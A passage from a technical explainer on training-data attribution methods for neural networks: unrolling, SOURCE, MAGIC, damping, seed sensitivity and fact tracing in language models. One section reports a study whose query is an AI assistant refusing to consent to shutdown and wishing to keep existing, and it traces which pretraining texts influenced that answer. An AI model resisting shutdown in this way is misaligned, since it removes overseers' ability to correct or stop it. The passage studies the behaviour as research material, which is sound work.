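In-run Data Shapley (2024) also scores examples step by step. At each step, it divides the fall in the query's loss among the examples in the batch using the Shapley value, which averages an example's contribution over all possible orders of adding the examples. It needs no retraining because it varies only which gradients enter a single step.

To first order, each example's contribution is the same whoever else is in the batch, so its Shapley value is just the TracIn term, (η/b) × gᵢ·g_q. A second-order version takes account of the curvature of the query's loss:

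share of i = (η/b) × gᵢ·g_q − ½(η/b)² × gᵢᵀH_qG,

where H_q is the Hessian of the query's loss and G is the sum of the gradients in the batch. The new term splits the interaction between any two examples equally. For the value 6 in the example above, it subtracts ½ × 0.0625 × 144 × 2 = 9 from the first-order estimate of 12, which gives +3, the exact TracIn score.

The first-order version adds little to training time. Like K-FAC, it uses the fact that a layer's gradient for one input vector is a column times a row, both of which ordinary training already computes. The dot product of two gradients equals the dot product of their columns times the dot product of their rows, so in a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, it takes 2,000 multiplications instead of a million.

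The scores measure influence in one model's actual training run. The queries must be available during training because the method computes their gradients alongside those of the batch. Scoring a query that arises after deployment requires repeating the run or using saved checkpoints, so the method suits a fixed validation set better than an investigation of unexpected outputs.

### Carrying a change through later steps

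TracIn and in-run Data Shapley measure only an example's effect at its own step, but later steps can amplify or undo that effect. In the run with the order 6, 2, 1, skipping the first step leaves θ at 0 instead of 3. The next two steps each halve the difference, so training ends at 1 instead of 1.75. The query's loss rises from 0.0625 to 1, so the true influence is +0.94, much less than TracIn's +3.

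Unrolling tracks the change through the rest of the run. Let uₜ be the rate at which the parameters after t steps respond to a change in example i's weight. It starts at zero, and differentiating the gradient-descent update gives

uₜ₊₁ = (I − ηₜHₜ)uₜ − (ηₜ/b)gᵢ,

where Hₜ is the Hessian of the batch loss and the last term appears only if i is in the batch. The factor I − ηₜHₜ shrinks the change in directions of positive curvature and enlarges it in directions of negative curvature. After the last step, T, the influence estimate is −g_q·u_T. The derivation doesn't require the loss to be convex or the training to have converged.

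| Method | Calculation for the value 6 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact TracIn | 4 − 1 | +3 |
| TracIn formula | 0.25 × (−12) × (−4) | +12 |
| Unrolling without Hessians | 0.25 × (−12) × (−0.5) | +1.5 |
| Full unrolling | 1.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 | +0.375 |
| Training without the step | 1 − 0.0625 | +0.94 |

Full unrolling gives the exact change in the parameter here, a fall of 0.75. The remaining error comes from treating the query's loss as linear in the parameter, which is a poor approximation for such a large change.

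There are two ways to organise the calculation, with different computing and storage requirements. HyDRA (2021) works forwards through the training run and keeps a separate vector u for every training example. Afterwards, any query takes one dot product per example. However, each vector is as large as the model. For GPT-2 small and 232,585 sequences, the vectors would fill about 115 terabytes, as much as the models from complete leave-one-out retraining.

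According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, including the Hessians makes HyDRA about 1,000 times slower. HyDRA therefore also has a fast version that sets them to zero. This version is the same as TracIn except that it treats regularisation differently and uses the query's final gradient instead of its gradient at each step. It no longer tracks how later steps change an example's effect, although tracking this was the main reason for unrolling.

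SGD-influence, which Satoshi Hara and colleagues published in 2019, works backwards from the query's gradient at the end of training, multiplying it by I − ηₜHₜ for each earlier step. Whenever it reaches a step that used example i, it takes the dot product with that example's gradient. One backward pass scores every training example, but each query needs its own pass. The method also stores the parameters from every step, which would take about 5 terabytes for a 10,000-step run of GPT-2 small.

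Hammoudeh and Lowd list a convex loss as an assumption of SGD-influence, while Kobayashi and colleagues say that the method doesn't need one. The recursion works for any smooth loss, although it may be less accurate when small changes grow from step to step. HyDRA and SGD-influence both follow one particular training run.

### SOURCE

SOURCE, which Juhan Bae and others introduced in 2024, divides the training run into a few segments and treats the curvature and the average gradients as constant within each, so it doesn't have to go through every step.

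Consider a direction with curvature c in a segment of K steps with learning rate η. On average, example i pushes the parameters by ηgᵢ/n per step, and every later step multiplies earlier pushes by 1 − ηc. By the end of the segment, the pushes add up to approximately

(gᵢ/n) × (1 − e^(−ηKc)) / c.

In steep directions, the exponential is nearly zero, so the expression is approximately gᵢ/(nc), the influence-function formula. In flat directions, it approaches ηKgᵢ/n, where gᵢ/n is multiplied by the learning rate and the number of steps, as in TracIn. With η = 0.01 and K = 1,000, the multiplier on gᵢ/n is 0.1 for a curvature of 10, the same as 1/c. For a curvature of 0.001, the multiplier is 9.95, while 1/c is 1,000. The length of training therefore limits the effect of flat directions, whereas an ordinary influence function relies on a damping constant that someone has to choose. Later segments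 also shrink or grow the changes from earlier ones.

SOURCE estimates curvature with EK-FAC from a few checkpoints per segment, so three segments take roughly three times as much curvature work as one influence function. That work is done upfront and reused for every query, but each query must still be compared with the training gradients from each segment. The checkpoints can come from a single run, but SOURCE replaces the actual sequence of batches with averages, so its scores reflect the particular data order of one run less than exact unrolling does.

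### MAGIC

MAGIC, from Ilyas and Engstrom, works backward through the whole training run to compute the exact derivative of the query's loss with respect to each training example's weight. It applies to modern training runs, including those that use Adam.

The main obstacle is memory. The training state of a model with two billion parameters, including Adam's two running averages, takes about 24 gigabytes, so storing it for 1,000 steps would take about 24 terabytes. MAGIC uses an algorithm called REPLAY, which keeps a small number of these states and recomputes the others when the backward pass reaches them. *MathaMAGICal* (2026), which uses MAGIC to study how models acquire abilities, gives the computation for a run of T steps as T + T log T training steps, with storage for about log T states. If the logarithm is to base 2, a 1,000-step run takes the equivalent of about 11,000 steps. Storing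 more states reduces the recomputation. MAGIC's result also splits into a contribution from each step, so it shows when during training an example mattered.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random 1% subsets of the training data and retraining with the same seed and data order. The average rank correlation between MAGIC's predictions and the actual losses was 0.96 for a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned to follow instructions. The best existing method reached 0.25 on the classifier, and none did better than guessing on Gemma-2B. MAGIC's predictions were also the right size, whereas those of the other methods had to be rescaled before they could be plotted against the actual losses.

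Part of this gap comes from how the test is designed. Some of the variation between fixed-seed runs is specific to that seed, and a method such as TRAK, which averages over networks, isn't designed to predict it. The test also removes only 1% of the data, and MAGIC's accuracy should fall as removals get larger because it extrapolates linearly from the full dataset. Even so, the result is strong evidence that earlier methods scored low largely because they approximated the derivative badly, not because networks respond to their data in inherently unpredictable ways.

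MAGIC requires smooth training, meaning that a small change in the data weights produces only a small change in the derivative. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth, but Ilyas and Engstrom say that small modifications can often fix this. The analyst also has to reproduce the run exactly, so someone who has only the finished model can't use the method.

MAGIC's scores apply to one particular trained model. Averaging them over runs with different seeds would describe the training procedure, but would require repeating the whole computation for each seed. One backward pass through the training run predicts how removing any group of examples would affect the model's output on one query, but a second query needs another pass through the entire run.

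### Sharing backward passes between queries

Because differentiation is linear, a single backward pass can handle a weighted sum of queries as easily as one query. An analyst needs only one pass to find which examples affect the average loss on 1,000 test questions, but would normally need 1,000 passes to get separate scores for each question.

In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) try to recover the separate scores from fewer passes. They choose B weighted sums of the queries and run MAGIC's backward calculation on each, which gives B lists of scores. They then approximate each query's list by the closest combination of those B lists. Finding these combinations requires one extra forward calculation through training for each backward pass.

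The best choice of weighted sums depends on the purpose. The MAGE version minimises the total error in the scores, so queries with large scores dominate. The SPELL version counts every query equally, which suits the linear datamodeling score. If MAGIC's predictions are accurate, a query's linear datamodeling score is approximately the length of its approximated list divided by the length of its true list. On a small image classifier and a language model with 92 million parameters, each version outperformed the available alternatives at its own objective.

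The saving depends on how much the queries have in common. If 1,000 queries depended on training examples in completely unrelated ways, 100 backward passes could capture on average only a tenth of the squared length of their score lists, so the typical correlation would be about √0.1, or 0.32. Queries about the same subject, or repeated samples of the same kind of error, should need far fewer passes.

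## How much estimates depend on hyperparameters and random seeds

The deletion formula for least squares has no settings to choose and no random seed, so two analysts with the same data get the same scores. For a deep network, scores can change with the network's hyperparameters, such as learning rate or width, the estimator's settings, such as the damping constant, and the random seed used in training.

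Tuning an estimator can remove only the errors caused by its own settings. Training with a different learning rate or seed produces a different network, and an example's true influence on it may differ. Training choices also affect how well the estimator's assumptions hold, so influence is harder to estimate for some networks than for others.

### The fragility experiments

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, measured how training choices affect the accuracy of influence functions. They began with networks trained on the Iris dataset, which were small enough to compute the exact Hessian. They trained each network for 60,000 steps, then removed one training flower at a time and continued training from those parameters for 7,500 steps. They used the test flower with the highest loss as the query, and compared the estimated and measured effects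 of removing each of the most influential sixth of the training flowers.

With weight decay, a penalty on the squared parameters, the influence estimates had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the results of retraining, compared with 0.51 without it. The penalty adds curvature in every direction. Without it, the Hessian had no inverse, so computing the estimates required damping of 0.001. Widening a network with one hidden layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Deeper networks also gave worse estimates, though raising the weight decay from 0.03 to 0.075 in one of them increased the correlation from 0.47 to 0.72.

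The next table gives rank correlations for larger image classifiers, ordered roughly from shallowest to deepest. Each correlation covers the 40 training images most influential for the test image with the highest loss.

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | not tested | not tested |
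| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

Weight decay helped every network on MNIST, but two of the four on CIFAR-10 did better without it. With only 40 images, chance can produce a correlation of 0.3, so the ResNet-50 results are hard to tell from zero.

The correlation also varied with the query, from 0.92 to 0.38 across test images for a small convolutional network trained on a tenth of MNIST. It was much lower for training images with modest scores than for the top 100. Modest scores lie close together, so small errors can reorder them.

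On ImageNet, Basu and colleagues tested two queries and found correlations below 0.15. They also trained the original network for two more passes over the full training set. The loss fell by 0.68 on one query and rose by 0.07 on the other. Training had not fully converged, so the loss could change for reasons unrelated to removing an image.

### Objections to the evaluation

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth. They attribute the earlier trend to a lack of repetition. This is plausible for the width result, because with at most 25 flowers compared, one network could score 0.82 and another 0.56 by chance. However, they retrained and computed influence for only the last layer. With the earlier layers fixed,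 training that layer is a convex problem at any depth, so the replication is weak evidence about influence in the whole network.

Epifano and colleagues also object to using rank correlation to measure agreement. They show two networks with correlations of about 0.85. In one, the estimates match the true changes apart from their scale, but in the other they differ greatly. Rank correlation can therefore overstate agreement, but that doesn't explain why so many correlations were low.

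Their objection to the retraining procedure is stronger. When they removed an MNIST image and continued training, the loss on the query fluctuated, which suggests that the network had left its minimum. Basu and colleagues had checked that retraining from scratch gave correlations similar to those from continued training, but the two methods gave quite different correlations in the networks that Bae and colleagues later tested.

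Epifano and colleagues conclude that low correlations don't prove the estimates wrong. But their own tests on larger networks also gave low correlations, and a flawed test can't show that the estimates are accurate either.

### What damping does to a ranking

Damping adds a constant λ to the curvature by which the estimate divides each product of matching gradient components. Unlike weight decay, it affects only the estimate, not the model.

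Suppose there are two directions, with curvatures of 10 and 0.001. The gradient's components along them are 1 and 0.1 for the query, 3 and 0 for training example A, and 1 and 0.1 for training example B. The last column gives B's score if a small error changed B's second component to −0.1.

| Damping | Score of A | Score of B | Score of B with the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 10.10 | −9.90 |
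| 0.01 | 0.30 | 1.01 | −0.81 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

With too little damping, the nearly flat direction determines B's score, and a small error in the gradient reverses the sign of that score. A overtakes B at a damping of about 0.05, but the analyst can't tell from the scores which ranking is right.

Developers tune an ordinary model by checking its predictions against known answers in held-out data. To tune an influence estimator, they compare its scores with the results of retraining. They can reuse one set of retrained models to test many damping values, but they can't produce that set if the model is too large to retrain.

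*Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) varied the settings of several methods on two image tasks and a language task, and computed each linear datamodeling score from 50 retrained models. Raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the score of an influence function that used conjugate gradients. The best settings differed between tasks, so a value tuned on a small model may not suit a larger one.

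Hyperparameters also interact. TRAK and LoGRA became more sensitive to damping as the projection size grew, because a larger projected curvature matrix is closer to having no inverse. This helps explain why Park and colleagues, who used no damping, found that TRAK got worse beyond a certain projection size. Wang and colleagues found that a large projection gave better scores than a small one once they had tuned the damping.

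The analyst also chooses which saved checkpoint to take gradients from. The checkpoint from the fifth pass over the data worked best for a small MNIST network but poorly for a ResNet on photographs. Later checkpoints sometimes gave worse scores, and Wang and colleagues could not explain why.

### Choosing damping without retraining

Wang and colleagues propose a rule that needs only the trained model. Let aⱼ be the component of a query's gradient in direction j and cⱼ the curvature there, which they estimate from the training gradients. For each candidate λ, compute

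Tₖ = Σⱼ cⱼaⱼ² / (cⱼ + λ)ᵏ for k = 1, 2 and 3, and then ξ = T₂ / √(T₁T₃).

The ratio ξ lies between 0 and 1. It is near 1 when the damping is so heavy that every direction gets almost the same multiplier, 1/(cⱼ + λ), and far lower when a few flat directions get very large multipliers. The rule averages ξ over a set of queries and picks the λ that brings the average closest to 0.5. For the query in the example above, ξ is 0.10 with no damping and reaches 0.5 at a λ of about 0.07, where A narrowly outranks B.

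The theory behind the rule is incomplete. Wang and colleagues prove, under some technical assumptions, that more damping improves the expected correlation when ξ is below a second quantity. Computing that quantity would require retraining, so they use 0.5 instead, which worked in their experiments. Thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well.

Across six settings, from logistic regression to a network that generates music, the rule's choice of the damping value λ was generally much better than no damping and often close to the best value. Setting λ to a fixed percentile of the curvatures did not work consistently. The rule covers only damping, and it could be validated only on models small enough to retrain.

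When retraining is possible, a better statistical estimate reduces the computation needed for tuning. A rank correlation computed from few subsets is biased, and Vary and colleagues correct for this bias. On a small image classifier, the corrected estimate was as accurate with 32 subsets as the uncorrected one was with 96.

### The learning rate and the optimiser

*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests unrolling, which follows the effect of a missing example through later training steps. To measure the true effect, the researchers left an example out of a single step, kept everything else the same, and finished the run. If training makes only one pass over the data, this is the same as never using the example.

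Every model was trained with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser that most large models now use. The existing method, SGD-influence, assumes plain gradient descent, while the paper's own method, AdamW-influence, follows the updates that AdamW makes. The table gives rank correlations between the estimated and true effects at the highest and lowest learning rates reported for each model.

| Model | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
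|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, MNIST | 10⁻³ | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Small fully connected network, MNIST | 10⁻⁵ | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 10⁻³ | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 10⁻⁵ | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁴ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁵ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
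| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Leaving an example out of a training step shifts the parameters by an amount roughly proportional to the learning rate. The formula is a linear approximation, so its error grows roughly with the square of that shift. Dividing the learning rate by ten therefore divides the effect by about ten and the error by about a hundred. Errors also accumulate over the remaining steps. For examples used near the end of training, when few steps remained, AdamW-influence ranked the members of a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates that Deng and colleagues tested on the MNIST networks.

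Analysts can't improve their estimates for an existing model by lowering the learning rate, because that produces a different model. The small MNIST networks trained for fewer than 100 steps, and each AdamW step moves a parameter by at most about the learning rate. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, no parameter can have moved by much more than 0.001, so the networks had probably learned very little.

SGD-influence assumes plain gradient descent, which causes errors when the model was trained with AdamW, but a better formula can correct them. AdamW keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and its steps are proportional to the first average divided by the square root of the second. If one parameter usually has gradients of about 0.01 and another about 1, and removing an example changes both by 0.001, plain gradient descent would shift the two parameters equally, but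 AdamW would shift the first about 100 times as much. SGD-influence therefore gives too little weight to changes in parameters with small gradients. It also ignores how the running averages carry the change into later steps.

AdamW-influence tracks the changes in the parameters and in both averages, which takes about three times as much computation and working memory as SGD-influence. To make this feasible, Deng and colleagues keep only a random subset of the parameters. For the language models, they average the results over ten such subsets. MAGIC also avoids the mismatch, because it differentiates the training procedure the developers used.

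The correlation of 0.665 for Llama comes from a run of only 64 steps, a single pass over 512 examples in batches of eight. A pretraining run has far more steps in which errors can accumulate. Deng and colleagues also derive a formula that predicts, without retraining, which examples have the largest errors in their estimated parameter changes. On the MNIST networks, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of between 0.83 and 0.89 with the true errors.

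Of the seven main methods in their survey, Hammoudeh and Lowd mark only influence functions and HyDRA as sensitive to hyperparameters. The results for SGD-influence are consistent with HyDRA's rating, since both methods unroll training. TracIn is not marked as sensitive, but its usual formula also assumes plain gradient descent and linear changes, so the same training choices should affect it. This is an inference, because Deng and colleagues did not measure TracIn's correlation with the true effects. The survey's table omits TRAK and LoGRA, which Wang and colleagues found to be sensitive.

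### How much scores change with the seed

K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, trained small networks on 1,000 images to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They compared the scores each method gave for different networks. The table gives average rank correlations between two sets of scores for the same query. In the last column, each set is an average over 20 networks.

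| Method | Different initial parameters | Different data order | Both different | Both different, averaged over 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.037 | 0.046 | 0.050 | 0.130 |
| Influence function | 0.014 | 0.066 | 0.035 | −0.004 |
| TracIn, exact form | 0.693 | 0.432 | 0.485 | 0.709 |
| TracIn, checkpoints | 0.830 | 0.954 | 0.746 | 0.936 |
| Representer points | 0.906 | 0.982 | 0.935 | 0.995 |

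Leave-one-out retraining used the same initial parameters with and without each example, so its scores should be nearly exact for each network. The scores still had almost no correlation between networks because the influence itself changed, which no estimator setting could fix. The influence functions used the exact Hessian, so the solver did not cause their instability, but K and Søgaard found that small changes in damping altered the scores a lot.

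Basu and colleagues found that the accuracy of influence functions varied little between seeds for two small networks. This is consistent with the table, because an estimate can match the effect of retraining equally well in two runs even if that effect differs between them.

Stable scores aren't necessarily accurate. K and Søgaard added a visual trigger to some training images and mislabeled them, then checked whether each method traced test images containing the trigger back to those training images. Every method succeeded on the digits, using scores averaged over 20 networks. On handwritten letters, representer points failed even though their scores were stable, while both forms of TracIn succeeded.

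In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) tested whether the effect of each training image was distinguishable from noise. They trained a model ten times with each image and ten times without it, took five checkpoints from each run, and computed a p-value for every pair of training and test images. In a well-calibrated test, images with no effect would have an average p-value of 0.5. With 150 MNIST images, the average was 0.025 when only the batches varied and 0.331 when the initial parameters varied. With 500 CIFAR-10 images, the averages were 0.487 and 0.692, so the effect of a typical image was undetectable.

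Some pairs showed a consistent effect. Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting influence estimates only for such pairs, but identifying them directly requires the repeated retraining that estimates are meant to avoid. A consistent estimate does not show that the effect itself is consistent. In the MNIST test with varying initial parameters, a score based on the angle between gradients was consistent, with an average p-value of 0.003, although the effects of retraining were mostly noise.

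Influence may be more stable for whole categories of data than for individual examples. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports scores for PolyPythia, a set of language models trained with several seeds. The kinds of text that contributed most and least at each stage of training were largely the same across seeds, except in one run where training failed. Data order seemed to matter slightly more than initial parameters. Combining scores by category averages out some of the noise in individual examples, so these results don't show that single documents have stable scores.

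### What averaging over models costs

Averaging an estimator's scores over E networks reduces their noise. Vary and colleagues use the approximation

correlation with E networks = limiting correlation / √(1 + c/E),

where c is the variance of the estimator's noise divided by the variance of its noise-free predictions. If c is 9, one network achieves 32% of the limiting correlation, ten achieve 73% and a hundred achieve 96%. The limit itself depends on the estimator, and may be low if its approximations are poor. Vary and colleagues could usually predict the accuracy of a larger ensemble from two networks, to within 0.008. An analyst can therefore check whether averaging is worthwhile before training the rest.

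When networks are trained independently, the computation for training and gradients grows in proportion to the number of networks, E, as does the storage for projected gradients. For TRAK on CIFAR-10, 100 networks need about 400 gigabytes of storage. *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution* (Deng, 2024) replaces many of the independent networks with variants of the same network. One version applies different dropout masks, and the other trains several sets of small added modules called LoRA adapters. These ensembles reduced training time and storage by up to 80% each and query time by up to 60%, with similar accuracy.

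For a large pretrained model, there may only be enough compute to train adapters. But they all start from the same pretrained parameters, so averaging over them can't measure how an example's influence would differ in another pretraining run.

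## Influence estimates for language and image generators

A classifier's query usually comes with a label, so the analyst can trace the loss on that label back to training examples. When a model generates text or an image, there may be no label, and the analyst must first choose a number to describe the output. That choice affects which training examples rank highest.

### What to measure

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The most common measurement treats the text as its own label. For a text of T tokens,

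loss = −Σₜ ln pₜ,

where pₜ is the probability of token t given the tokens before it. This is minus the logarithm of the sequence likelihood, the probability of the whole text. If the text answers a prompt, analysts usually count only the answer's tokens. A two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.11 + 2.30 = 2.41, nearly all of it from the second token.

Another option is a token margin, which compares the actual token's probability, p, with that of the alternatives. TRAK uses the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).

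A third option is to subtract the influence on a wrong sentence from the influence on a nearly identical correct one. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) did this in *Under the Influence* with pairs such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". Training texts about boys or injuries should affect both sentences about equally, so the subtraction leaves mainly the texts relevant to the pronoun. The subtraction was essential for reflexive pronouns, but for some other kinds of grammar it gave much the same ranking of texts as using the correct sentence alone.

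A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. During training, the developer adds noise to a real image, the network predicts that noise, and the loss is the squared error of the prediction, averaged over many noise levels. Users care about the probability of generating a particular image, which is hard to compute, so analysts use proxies. In their survey, Deng and colleagues list three: the diffusion loss on the image, the size of the predicted noise, and the predicted noise itself.

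### How the loss changes the ranking

The standard training loss for one token, called cross-entropy, is −ln p, and its gradient is −∇p/p. The gradient of the negative log-odds is −∇p/(p(1 − p)). Therefore

gradient of cross-entropy = (1 − p) × gradient of negative log-odds.

As the probability p that a model assigns to a token approaches 1, the token's cross-entropy gradient approaches zero. Suppose document A contains a token that gives the answer to a query. The model predicts that token with probability 0.99, and its log-odds gradient has a dot product of 10 with the query's gradient. Document B has a loosely related token, with probability 0.2 and a dot product of 1. Using cross-entropy gradients multiplies each dot product by 1 − p, so A scores 0.1 and B scores 0.8. With log-odds gradients, the scores are 10 and 1, which reverses the ranking.

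If the query is a single token, changing the loss used for it multiplies every score by the same factor, which doesn't change the ranking. Only the loss used for the training documents can then affect the ranking. With a longer query, changing the query's loss also changes how much weight each of its tokens gets.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports large effects of this kind in a four-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on invented facts. One document that taught the queried fact ranked 582nd out of 1,000 with cross-entropy and first with log-odds. Another rose from 1,499th out of 1,500 to 12th. In that document, cross-entropy gave the highest scores to the names of irrelevant items, while log-odds gave higher scores to the words that stated the outcome.

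Log-odds scores depart from the derivation of influence functions because the model's training loss is cross-entropy. Near the trained parameters, the effect of removing a document depends on its cross-entropy gradient. But that gradient poorly reflects what the document contributed earlier in training, before the model learned the fact, which may be why log-odds works better. Deng and colleagues call the same weakness a "low-loss penalty" because influence functions rank confidently predicted examples as uninfluential.

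In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) found the opposite, that loss gradients worked better than a margin. They attribute the margin's poor results largely to a correction applied to whole documents instead of individual tokens. Yu and colleagues apply log-odds to each token, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to.

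### Influential text in a 52-billion-parameter model

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* applied influence functions to large language models in 2023, and later work has extended them to whole pretraining corpora and to diffusion models. The 2024 version of Hammoudeh and Lowd's survey lists retraining methods and TracIn, but not influence functions, as having been used on generative models.

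One query in the 2023 study was a conversation in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down and says that it would like to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential sequences all shared short strings of tokens, such as "continue" and "existing", with the query but had little to do with its meaning. One was about bishops in colonial America. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a computer named Hal seems lonely and asks its crew why they must leave. Another described a man close to death in a desert. These sequences shared few words with the query but had a related theme.

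Grosse and colleagues also found that influence was spread over many training sequences, which suggests that the model wasn't simply reciting a handful of memorised passages. However, a sequence had almost no influence when its key phrases came in the opposite order from the query's. For example, a training text that names an office and then its holder would barely affect a query that names the holder first.

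The assistant in the shutdown conversation was a fine-tuned model, but the analysis covered only pretraining. It also covered only part of the pretraining corpus, so more influential sequences may exist. The examples are good evidence that influence estimates for large models capture more than shared words, but they can't show that the model would have answered differently without those passages.

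### Examples that state a fact and examples that influence it

Fact tracing looks for the training text that led a model to give a factual answer. Chang and colleagues show a web page retrieved for the prompt "Jacques-Louis David was born in the city of" and the answer "Paris". The page gives the painter's birthplace and date of birth. A passage like this states the fact, but other passages may have influenced the model's answer more.

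To compare the two, Chang and colleagues pretrained an eight-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens of web text, divided into 365 million examples. Their method, TrackStar, scores every example without first narrowing the search:

1. Compute the gradient of each example's loss and divide each entry by its typical size, which the training optimiser has already recorded.
2. Project the gradient to 65,536 numbers.
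3. Correct for curvature with a matrix estimated from both training examples and queries. Including the queries reduces the weight of directions that all of them share, such as the wording of a question template.
4. Scale the result to length 1.

Chang and colleagues tested 5,415 facts, each stated in an average of 2.5 of the 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences they searched first. They measured how highly each method ranked the sentences that stated the fact. They also used the tail-patch test, which measures influence as the change in the answer's probability after one more training step on a retrieved example.

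TrackStar was best at finding examples that influenced the answer. BM25, a decades-old search formula that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight, was better at finding passages that stated the fact. Many of TrackStar's top examples stated it too, but others reinforced general patterns the model had learned about a type of relation, a common entity or a name. The gap narrowed as models grew and trained on more text.

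The number of candidates also matters. When TRAK searched for the right sentences among 300 distractors, its mean reciprocal rank was 0.401. Among all 19.6 million sentences, it fell to 0.001, and training on the sentences that TRAK retrieved made the correct answers less likely. A test with a few hundred candidates is therefore weak evidence of how well a method searches a full corpus.

### Repetition, distractors and diluted scores

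In natural text, a fact's wording, frequency and context all vary at once, so it is hard to tell why a method fails to find the fact's source. Yu and colleagues built a benchmark, CATT, that changes one of these at a time. In one task, the model learns invented functions that always return the same value, and in the other, it learns arbitrary rules for sorting objects into queues. The facts are fictitious, so the model can have learned them only from the fine-tuning documents.

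The score for a fact stated in N documents is the share of those documents ranked in the top N. On the function task, increasing N from 1 to 50 lowered TRAK's score from about 0.9 to below 0.1 and EK-FAC's from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding documents that copied the query's format but described irrelevant functions lowered TRAK's score almost to zero. On the sorting rules, no gradient-based method scored above 0.32. The number of different facts mattered less. BM25 did well throughout because the function names and rule attributes were distinctive words.

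Some of the decline with repetition may be correct, since each of 50 documents that teach the same fact has little leave-one-out influence. A low score on this benchmark therefore shows that a method is bad at finding sources, but its estimates of influence may still be accurate.

Yu and colleagues found another cause by scoring each token separately. Only a few tokens in a supporting document concern the queried fact, and averaging over the whole document buries their scores in noise. They tried two remedies, log-odds gradients and averaging only the ten highest token scores. With 50 documents per fact and distractors present, plain gradient dot products scored as follows:

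| Loss | All tokens | Top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Across six methods and all versions of the benchmark, the two changes together raised the average score by between 35 and 72 percentage points.

They also tested log-odds on FTRACE-TREX, an existing benchmark of real facts, by removing the highest-ranked documents, retraining with eight seeds and measuring the fall in factual accuracy. Switching to log-odds increased the fall from 8% to 40% for TRAK. Using both remedies increased it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. Selecting the top tokens made little difference here, changing the result by at most six points either way. The evidence is therefore stronger for changing the loss than for discarding tokens, which also requires choosing how many to keep. All the CATT answers were single tokens, so longer outputs remain untested.

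### A controlled test on pretraining data

Fine-tuning on invented facts is a tidy setting, and pretraining is much messier. Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence methods find the right pretraining data by first establishing what the right data was:

1. Choose a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and separate the training sentences that contain it from the rest.
2. Train one model on everything and another without those sentences.
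3. Keep only the queries that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
4. Check what share of the ten highest-ranked training sentences have the property.

One study trained GPT-2-style models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. With 5.6 billion tokens, filtering out training sentences with words such as "any" and "anymore" in negative contexts lowered accuracy on that construction from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

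The share of correct sentences in the top ten was 86% for "there are" constructions with words like "few", about 51% for negative-context words and for certain questions, and 30% for reflexive pronouns. BM25 found the right sentences for reflexive pronouns every time, because those sentences contain distinctive words such as "himself". K-FAC was the best of the three influence methods on grammar. TrackStar was best on facts, and gradient similarity with no curvature correction was the weakest.

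For facts, the share was at most 35% in a general corpus and 26% in Wikipedia. Of the top ten sentences that K-FAC retrieved from Wikipedia, 66% mentioned only one of the fact's two entities, for example Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. About a fifth were fragments with no full verb, such as a place name followed by a date. Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that scaling gradients to length 1 gives too much weight to a single name in a very short text.

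These figures probably understate how well the methods did on facts. For less common entities, the filter removed every sentence that mentioned either entity in a fact, so the second model was also trained without sentences that mentioned only one of them. The scoring still counted those sentences as misses. Facts are also hard to isolate. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy by only three to four percentage points, leaving 52 usable facts in the general corpus and 261 in Wikipedia. Filtering sometimes improved the model's answers. Without sentences about Warsaw, for example, the model stopped preferring Warsaw to Prague as the Czech capital.

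The study used one seed and small models, and searched a sample of about five million sentences. Because it included retraining, it provides stronger evidence than retrieval tests that rely on assumptions about which passages matter.

### When simpler methods are enough

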